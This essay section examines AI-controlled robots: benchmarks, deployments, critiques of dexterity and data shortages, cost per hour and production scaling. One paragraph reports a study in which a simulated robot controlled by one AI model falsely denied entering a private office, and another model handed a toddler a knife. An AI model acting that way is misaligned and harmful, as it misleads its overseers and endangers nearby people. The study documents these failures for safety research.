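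The few cases where these factors varied separately suggest that progress depends on a combination of them. Contestants in the speedrun made training 33 times faster on the same hardware, though they needed a lot of computer time to test ideas that mostly failed. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Nobody would offer 30% of the computing power if computing power alone determined the pace of progress. Hanson had asked in 1998 how much one input was worth in terms of the other, and these answers give a rough first answer, though the choice was hypothetical.

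## What robots can do: tests, demonstrations and deployments

The fourth step of the hardware argument is that a general intelligence could control a body, so a machine that could think like a person could also learn to cook, lay bricks or care for a sick person. Nobody can test this directly until AGI exists, but engineers have connected today's most general AI models to robots, and the results help show how much of physical work depends on intelligence.

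Predictions about robots have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects decades of forecasts for household and general-purpose robots. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst told *Time* that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 South Korea's information minister expected every Korean household to have a robot by 2020.

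### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution had been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent.

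Ten years later, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He compared improving computers to a flood that had reached the foothills by 1998, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

Robots are matching humans at locomotion well before hand-eye coordination. Fung reports in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that the humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a 2026 competition in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. Yet no robot can reliably do a load of laundry from the basket to the ironing. Laundry is harder because a shirt changes shape whenever a robot picks up a corner, whereas a running track is predictable.

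Moravec wanted robots to repeat the evolution of vertebrates because he thought human reasoning rested on older animal skills. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with the abilities of a lizard by 2010, mouse-like robots that learn from experience around 2020, monkey-like robots that rehearse tasks in simulation around 2030, and robots that reason like people around 2040.

He thought the lizard-like robots would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Vacuuming robots did become common. Rodney Brooks says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. But as of August 2026, he knew of no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van into a house. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), found that no robot had yet taken a trash bag out of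 an indoor bin and closed it.

The stages have also come out of order. Robots now rehearse in simulation and plan with language models, but they still can't do all the chores forecast for the lizard stage.

### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer programmed. Newer robots often use a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Each recording contains the camera images, the instruction and the position of every motor over time, and the model learns to predict the movements. In use, the model receives the latest images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and it produces motor commands many times a second. Engineers call a program that turns sensor readings into movements a policy.

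Long jobs also need planning. In the Google DeepMind system described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), a reasoning model talks to people, breaks a job into steps and checks progress, while a VLA carries out each step. A job can take several minutes and hundreds of decisions. A smaller VLA can run on the robot's own computer where there is no internet connection.

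A separate network may handle balance and posture. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a small network (1.5 million parameters) from Nvidia and its collaborators. It converts goals, such as the positions of the head and hands, into rapid signals for a humanoid's motors.

Broad training seems to help with physical skills. The Toyota Research Institute trained a model on many tasks, adapted it to each one, and compared it with models trained on a single task. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task.

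### Where the training data come from

Developers train robots mainly by demonstration. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explains that someone steers a robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and developers train a model on the recordings. The company Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most tasks in a set of challenges that Holson devised.

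Simulation is much faster. The HOVER network completed a year of practice in about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, then controlled a real robot without further training. Google uses its language model Gemini 4 Argon to build a digital copy of a filmed scene and generate thousands of practice runs in it, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

Robots can also learn at work. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) reports that the machines recorded 22 years' worth of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages.

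Moravec counted on engineers copying what one robot learned into all the others. That works for identical robots, but Fung points out that a skill can't simply be copied between robots with different hands, joints and sensors. Transferring skills is getting easier, however. Parada reports that Google's on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

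### Putting language models in charge

If general intelligence is most of what a robot needs, a good language model should be able to control one with little special training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests this idea on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised five times on each of ten household and industrial tasks and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, in scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

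The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models succeeded in every attempt to steer the robot around packages in a warehouse, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Astra also succeeded in every attempt at the tasks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor, and in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

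Grasping caused the most trouble. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the nine models placed a total of five dishes in the rack in 90 dishwasher attempts. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without using its fingers. In a separate experiment with a fragile dish, seven of the models broke it at least once.

General models do better with a robot arm, which doesn't have to balance. Nvidia tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated handling tasks. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time with no extra training on robot data. The best specialised robot model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0%, and two that Nvidia ran itself scored 36.8% and 28.0%.

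This is the best evidence so far for the fourth step, because a model built mainly for other work did better than models built for robots. It was also slow and expensive, with each success costing about $36.40 in computing. A simpler set-up cut this to $1.96 and still succeeded 66.3% of the time, but each decision took about 18.6 seconds.

The choice of tasks can strongly affect how robot models rank. Astra briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it did well on tasks such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but badly on precise ones such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models had the opposite strengths, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking.

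In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues found in *Claude plays robotics* that language models directly controlling a simulated robot arm completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models did much better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA), though even the best supervisors usually did slightly worse than the VLA alone.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index that compares robot policies with an older model, π0. The best policy's relative ability rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous year. The index measures ability as odds, so a ninefold rise could mean winning 90% of comparisons instead of 50%. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. Performance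 on precision tasks also improved, after a year of no measurable progress.

Playground projects that if progress continues at its pace since September, the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

Some of the remaining difficulty comes from the software that connects a model to a robot. In an experiment by Robocurve, Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. New controls let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, without waiting for a new AI response after each one. The same model then succeeded in all 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes.

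A model also has to recognise what is going on around the robot. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but this did not always carry over to the robot. When controlling it, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers chose situations likely to expose failures, so such behaviour would be rarer in ordinary use.

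### Unfamiliar homes and longer chores

A household robot has to handle objects and rooms it has never encountered. The best systems succeed almost 90% of the time on RLBench, a set of simpler simulated tasks. But the best result on BEHAVIOR-1K, which has 1,000 more realistic household tasks, was 12.4%, according to Bug.hr's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*. The figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which appeared before the rapid gains of the autumn.

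Rivière and Denain looked at what robots could do by February 2026. A Physical Intelligence model trained on data from about 104 homes could tidy bedrooms and make beds in homes outside that data. It did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes, though it often failed on the first try. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home. The company reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took the robot at least ten times as long as they would take a person.

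Robots were further from doing longer chores. They had loaded dishwashers, wiped counters and scrubbed a pan, but none had cleaned a whole kitchen. They had also made an omelette and a peanut butter sandwich, but no general robot had made pasta or a salad, or learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

The type of hand makes a large difference. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives these success rates for the system that Google released in July:

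| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Precise insertion | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Sorting varied tools into kits | Two-fingered gripper | 78.9% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |
| Tying a trash bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
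| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |

The tasks differ, so the results in the table are not a direct comparison of the hands. But a robot meant to use every human tool would benefit from fingers, and robots still use fingers poorly.

Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed in November. In tests of more than 200 tasks, it succeeded 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task. Even if the success rate with the dustpan doubled, the robot would still fail at that task about a third of the time.

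### Robots with jobs

Google also tested the new version on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where Apollo 2 humanoids took loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96% of the time and corrected gaps in the trays by themselves. Apptronik, which makes Apollo, said that performance hardly dropped between the laboratory and the factory.

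That is good for a humanoid in a real factory, but still a high failure rate for routine work. If each bracket counts as one attempt, a robot that handles 1,000 a day would make 40 mistakes. The trial was a pilot, and other robots have done better on repetitive jobs. Rivière and Denain give figures for several, most of them in regular use:

| Robot | Job | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Help and limits |
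|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Unloading boxes | Over 99% | Faster | An employee brings it to the right place |
| Amazon's Vulcan | Picking and storing varied items | Over 99% | About the same | Calls a person for rare items it can't handle |
| CATL's humanoids | Plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | About the same | One task in a battery factory |
| DYNA's robot | Folding towels and napkins | 99% or more | 60% (napkins) | Ran for 24 hours without help |
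| Figure's humanoid | Turning and sorting parcels | 95% | 25% | One-hour demonstration |
| Loki's wheeled robot | Cleaning offices and campuses | Little public data | 10% (taking out trash) | Remote operators handle many unusual cases |

The figures for Stretch and Vulcan come from interviews with roboticists about warehouse robots in general. Slow robots can be useful if they work 20 hours a day, so Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle than unfamiliar objects and places. In a warehouse, the owner can arrange everything to suit the robot, and people can handle the exceptions. Goldberg says Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. A home or building site is much harder to control, and a robot that needs help every twenty minutes saves its owner little time.

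### Waymo and the job of driving

Waymo has gone furthest in automating a physical job done among the public. In November 2026 Fortune reported that its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Over that many miles, such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

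People still help self-driving cars. Brooks describes three groups: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open. The safety record therefore reflects the combined performance of the cars and their support staff. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks argues that the rate of human intervention will be the key measure of success for self-driving cars.

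Unusual situations remain a problem for driverless cars. Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. It later resumed, but on November 11 California barred its driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

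Driving has also progressed slowly. In 1998 Moravec could already cite long trips by Navlab, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle that followed roads using about 100 MIPS. Nearly thirty years later, driverless cars operate in some cities but are again not driving on freeways.

Other jobs may not take as long as driving has, because learning methods are much better now. But driving is easier than most manual work in one way, because a car has to avoid objects rather than handle them. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without harm, as Rivière and Denain point out, while a hand reaching for a glass can't. The record of driverless cars is therefore little guide to how soon robots will be able to use their hands.

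### Brooks on touch

Brooks is the best-known critic of the current effort to build humanoids. He is a former MIT professor who has built robots for decades, though his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to replace manual workers within decades.

He argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models work because they learn from huge amounts of data that engineers first put into a suitable form. Speech programs split sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image networks have a structure copied partly from the visual cortex. Language models receive text already divided into tokens. Nothing similar exists for touch, because people have never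 developed a way to record it, store it and play it back.

People rely heavily on touch when they use their hands. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that detect light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and other sensors measure stretch and tension in the muscles. In an experiment by the Swedish scientist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the matches and move her fingers normally.

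Brooks therefore thinks many companies are collecting the wrong data. Tesla films workers with cameras on helmets and backpacks, and Figure trains its robots on video of people doing everyday tasks. Video shows how hands move but not how hard they press or when an object starts to slip. He also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing, because a policy goes straight from the latest sensor readings to the next action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

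Brooks also argues that walking humanoids are dangerous to people nearby. They stay upright by using powerful motors to correct every wobble, so a falling robot can swing its metal legs hard enough to injure someone. The danger grows with size, because a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs at least eight times the energy. He advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized one. A commenter writing for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied that factories already separate robots from people, and that a version safe enough to work beside people was about two years away.

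Holson's challenges have since tested the argument about touch. He works with Brooks and chose tasks, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would require a robot to sense force. Physical Intelligence's robots did many of them within months, using only cameras. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision alone.

That is real evidence against Brooks, but it isn't conclusive. The robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts, and they seem to have learned particular locks, since they turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole. They were about five times slower than a person at using the key. Brooks's standard is a robot that can take over a worker's job without anyone rearranging the job, including tasks such as finding something by feel inside a bag.

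One reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her hands work very differently from other people's and that she couldn't do most factory jobs. Another reader suggested that robots might learn how things feel from images alone, just as language models learned to use words with no experience of what the words describe. However, small errors matter more in handling objects than in writing, because a slightly weak grip drops the glass, while a slightly wrong word rarely ruins a sentence.

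Developers may also add touch data. Google trained Gemini Robotics 2.5 partly on 5,000 hours of such data from robots handling objects. If touch data make robots dexterous within a few years, Brooks will have been right that touch was missing but will have overestimated how long dexterity would take. He also wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. That forecast is already wrong if CATL's robots save more than they cost.

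### Goldberg on the shortage of data

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but doubts it will happen soon. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of in 2025 held about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

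He doesn't think the usual remedies will close this gap. Remote control is slow because a person has to guide every movement. Simulation works well for walking and flying but poorly for handling objects, where the result can depend on friction and on errors smaller than a millimetre. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but computers can't yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from it.

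Goldberg proposes getting useful robots working now by combining learning with conventional engineering, which lets developers test and repair each part separately. The robots then collect data as they work, which improve their performance and help them learn related jobs. This is how Ambi's machines moved from sorting packages to stacking them. Goldberg co-founded Ambi and so has a stake in this approach, but the company's data support it.

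The figure of 100,000 years holds only if data collection never speeds up. About 120,000 robots working 20 hours a day could record that much data in a year. Amazon already has over a million robots, but most have limited autonomy, and robots that repeat one task produce repetitive data. General-purpose robots would produce more varied data, but companies won't use them in such numbers until they work well.

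Robots also don't have to learn everything from robot data, as the comparison assumes. Physical Intelligence needed only hours of new demonstrations for each task because its models had already learned from broader data. Astra did well on Nvidia's test with no additional robot training. Text and images evidently supply much of the information a robot needs about objects and instructions. Precise handling remains Astra's weak point on RoboDojo, which suggests that the shortage of robot data Goldberg describes is most serious for skills that depend on contact.

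### Whether faster research could close the gap

According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, expect the approach that produced chatbots to give humanoids the skills of surgeons, factory workers and butlers within a few years. AI may also help with robotics research. Google uses Gemini 4 Argon to build simulations and to work out from video why a robot failed. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* predicts that researchers will use Astra in similar ways. The simulations would help with Goldberg's problem only if they reproduced friction and contact well enough, which is still difficult.

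OpenAI disbanded its separate robotics team and moved the staff into its main research and applied groups, because general models had turned out to work on robots. It is also developing a humanoid, which Sam Altman wants to show in 2027. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs a robotics company, replied that robot companies have experience from robots working in factories and other real-world settings, which AI laboratories may lack.

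Such experience often turns up problems that nobody thought to simulate. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface but tripped on a rough, high-friction carpet, so the engineers bought a lot of carpets to test it on. AI can speed up the analysis after such a failure, but someone still has to run the physical tests.

### Computing power inside the robot

Berman and colleagues calculated that controlling a legged robot's motors directly takes about 83 commands a second. The language models they tested could give one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first, so they were 200 to 400 times too slow. They paused the simulation while each model generated a command, which isn't possible with a real robot that is losing its balance.

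Specialised models don't have this problem. The two that Nvidia ran responded in milliseconds, though they succeeded far less often than Astra. A robot can use a small model on board for movement and a large one in a data centre for planning, much as Google's system does. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that safe operation requires even the reasoning model to respond in under a second. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, also expects robots to keep small models on board, so that they don't need a constant connection. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, more optimistically describes delays and unreliability as temporary problems for general models that operate robots.

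Memory now limits which AI models a robot can run on board more than computing speed does. Nvidia rates its Jetson Thor, a computer made for robots, at about 10^15 dense 4-bit operations a second, using up to 130 watts. That matches Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain and is far more than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs. But even at 4 bits each, that model's 552 billion parameters would fill 276 gigabytes, and Thor has only 128 gigabytes of memory. A robot with Thor on board would have to connect to a bigger computer to use such a model, or run a smaller one.

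More computing power alone would not have made robots good at handling objects. Moravec thought finding objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, which he believed a home computer had by 2009. Seventeen years later, humanoids are only starting to pick parts out of bins on a production line, and they still fail once in 25 attempts.

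## Whether capable robots could be built cheaply and in large numbers

Even if engineers solve the remaining problems with robots' hands and with working in unfamiliar rooms, so that a robot can do a manual worker's job, little would change if the robot cost more than the worker or if factories could make only a few thousand a year. People who expect robots to take over physical work usually make three claims: a robot will cost less per hour than a person, yearly production can grow from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, and robots will build more robots, which will speed up production further. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, robots could cost less than workers for years and still be scarce.

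### What an hour of robot work costs

The hourly cost depends on more than the price of the robot:

cost of an hour's work = (price ÷ working life in hours + repairs + energy + computing + supervision) ÷ speed.

The terms in brackets are in dollars per hour the robot runs. Speed is relative to a person's, so a robot that works half as fast takes two hours to do an hour of human work, doubling its cost.

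Company accounts show what buyers pay for humanoid robots. UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells humanoids to factories, sold 1,079 full-size ones in 2025 for about 820 million yuan (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). That is about $113,000 each, though the revenue includes some services. Its rival Unitree charged much less, an average of about $25,000 per humanoid in 2025, down from about $85,000 in 2023 (eWeek, *Humanoid Robots Go Public*). Part of the fall is probably due to small models such as the child-sized G1, which costs around $13,500.

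If the $113,000 robot runs 20 hours a day for three years, or 21,900 hours, its purchase price comes to $5.16 an hour. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, allows a third of the price each year for repairs, which adds another $5.16. Each hour, electricity for a body that draws one kilowatt costs 20 cents at Shiller's price, and 10^15 operations a second in a data centre cost about 30 cents. If one person paid $30 an hour looks after five robots, supervision adds $6 per robot. The total is $16.82 an hour. If the robot works at half a person's speed, the work a person does in an hour costs about $34, slightly more than the worker costs.

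The speed and the number of supervisors are guesses, so it helps to change one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|
| No change | $34 |
| Robot works at 10% of a person's speed | $168 |
| Robot works at a person's full speed | $17 |
| Robot runs only 2,000 hours a year | $88 |
| Every robot needs its own supervisor | $82 |
| One supervisor looks after 20 robots | $25 |
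| Computing costs $10 an hour | $53 |
| Robot costs $25,000 | $18 |
| Robot is free and needs no repairs | $13 |
| $25,000, full speed, one supervisor for 20 | $4 |

Speed makes the most difference to cost, and Loki's slow cleaning robot and CATL's much faster humanoids show that both extremes are realistic. Supervision matters next most. In this example, even a robot that was free to buy would cost $13 an hour, almost all of it for the supervisor. One supervisor per robot is plausible, since *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) reports that most humanoid applications are specialised and often need a person to steer the robot remotely.

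Todd gets a much lower figure. He assumes a $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years, which comes to about 40 cents an hour, and roughly doubles that to cover repairs. Electricity adds 3 cents. Computing might start as high as $10 an hour, but he expects its cost to become negligible within six years as algorithms improve. The total would then be under $1 an hour, and he thinks a $2,000 robot could bring it below 20 cents. These figures assume the robot works at human speed without supervision.

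Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, makes the same assumptions in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker day and night would pay for itself in six weeks. With the speed, hours, repairs and supervision in the example above, payback would take about 30 weeks. That's still an excellent investment, so the case for cheap robot labour holds even under much worse assumptions than Binder's. The $113,000 robot, however, would wear out before it earned back its price.

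The allowance for repairs may be too small for robots with complicated hands. If a $5,000 pair of hands lasted 1,000 hours, replacing it would cost $5 per hour of use, about as much as the robot's purchase price adds in the example.

### How many robots companies make, and who buys them

Counts of humanoid robots for 2025 differ widely. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents robot makers, counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use. The research firm Omdia put shipments at roughly 13,000, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026). The counts differ partly because the IFR excludes robots shorter than 140 centimetres and those meant for research or entertainment.

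Production has grown quickly since then. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were 19,100 according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), and almost 25,000 according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). A Chinese industry group claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, but didn't disclose how it counted. Even the lowest of these half-year figures is above Omdia's total for all of 2025.

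Most of these robots don't do ordinary jobs. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes more than 60% of shipments to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 19% greet and guide customers. Manufacturing received 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots counted. The firm behind WAM's figure says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to perform at events.

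Other evidence also suggests that demand for working humanoids is still small. Unitree earned 73.6% of its humanoid revenue from research and education. Carmakers are testing fewer than 100 humanoids per plant, the IFR's secretary general said in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that Chinese regulators have slowed share listings by humanoid makers while they examine whether sales to state-backed projects reflect real demand.

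Conventional industrial robots are a much bigger business. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and 59% went to China. Five million are now in use, more than double the number seven years earlier. The IFR had forecast 575,000 installations for 2025, slightly below the actual number. It expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Steady growth in sales of these specialised machines is weak evidence of how fast a general-purpose robot would sell.

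### Targets and forecasts against deliveries

Tesla planned to produce 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. UBTECH, which Omdia ranked third in the world for 2025, sold only about 1,100 robots that year. In Counterpoint's ranking for the first half of 2026, the fifth-place company shipped just 650, and Tesla wasn't in the top five. Unless Tesla built thousands for its own use that nobody counted as shipments, it missed its first target badly and is far from the second. Agility Robotics aimed to build hundreds of robots in 2025 and seems to have come close. But its Oregon factory, which it says can build 10,000 a year, produces an estimated 150 to 500.

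Chinese makers have done better. UBTECH raised its 2026 target for factory humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, so it would need to deliver about 4,000 more in the second half to reach its target.

Bank of America forecast 18,000 shipments for 2025, which was above most counts but roughly right. Forecasts for 2030 are much further apart. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts about 510,000, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. JPMorgan forecasts 1.75 million, according to The Business Times' *Unitree Robotics surges 629% after US$904 million Shanghai IPO*. Banks earn money from trading and selling shares in robot makers, and their forecasts can change suddenly. In October JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's 2028 humanoid sales from 41,000 to 111,000 while upgrading the stock, according to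 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. One reason it gave was that Unitree's own chairman now expected a breakthrough within one to three years.

### How fast production could grow

Todd expects demand to reach about a billion robots a year if they can truly replace workers. To show that industry could meet it, he starts from cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If converted car factories were half as efficient by weight, they could make

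135 billion × 0.5 ÷ 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

He thinks the conversion might take less than five years, since American carmakers switched to making aircraft and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. If car factories can't be used, he expects growth to take far longer. Starting from 50,000, about what Counterpoint projects for 2026, it would take 14 years of doubling every year to reach a billion.

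But weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. One reader objected that a car is simple compared with a machine that has hundreds of precisely moving parts, that such machines are still largely built by hand, and that scaling up production would take 20 years. Another reader, in *How quickly could robots scale up*, guessed that output would reach a billion robots a year about one year after superintelligence arrives. Neither reader supported their estimate with production data.

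*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares production growth rates before and after sudden jumps in demand. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the wartime jump and 2.8-fold a year after it. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, but building the industry from nearly nothing still took four years. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor after the jump was 1.4 to 2.2 times what it had been before.

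Denain and Rivière then imagined that robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, when humanoid production might be 200,000 a year. Three years of wartime-style growth would raise production to between 10 and 30 million a year, but limits on factories and parts would probably keep it lower. A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and anything above 15 million possible only if things go unusually well.

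Making ten million robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 construction workers to build them and up to 120,000 people to run the production lines. That is a large project, but a rich country could do it. If each robot lasts three years, as Todd assumes, that output would sustain a fleet of only 30 million. A fleet of 300 million would need 100 million new robots a year, which is more than the number of cars the world makes in a year.

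### Parts, power and permission

A reducer is the set of gears between a motor and a joint. It lowers the motor's speed and increases its force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Current production of another type of reducer limits humanoids to the same number. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand were strong enough, because making reducers takes precise machining but not the clean rooms that chips require.

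Better hands would reduce the number of robots that the gear supply allows. The latest Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, the units that move a joint, in each hand. If every one needed a strain wave gear, the compact type used in wrists and fingers, the world's supply of 12 million a year would be enough for only about 107,000 robots. Simple grippers avoid this problem but limit the jobs a robot can do.

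Batteries are less of a constraint. Eight hours of work would take 2.4 kilowatt-hours at Todd's figure for Optimus's power use, or 8 kilowatt-hours at one kilowatt. Batteries for 100 million robots would use 12% to 40% of the world's annual battery production of 2 billion kilowatt-hours. The supply of motors is more vulnerable to politics, because the strongest ones use rare-earth magnets. China makes most of these magnets, and in 2025 it began requiring export licences for some of them.

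If 300 million robots all ran at once, they would need about 470 gigawatts, ten times what all data centres used in 2024. This assumes that each robot's body uses one kilowatt and that a data centre uses another 560 watts per robot to provide 10^15 operations a second.

Governments can also block foreign robots. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission moved to put foreign-made advanced robots on a list of regulated equipment, according to Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19* (2026). China shipped at least three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of the year, so American buyers could lose access to the cheapest humanoids.

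Robot prices will fall only if enough people buy robots while they are still expensive. Todd assumes that costs drop 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar power. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase, would then cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) points out that smartphones made cameras and motion sensors cheaper, and electric scooters did the same for motors and battery cells. No other product has done this for reducers and fingers. Elon Musk has said that nearly all of Optimus's parts are new and have no supply chain yet, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

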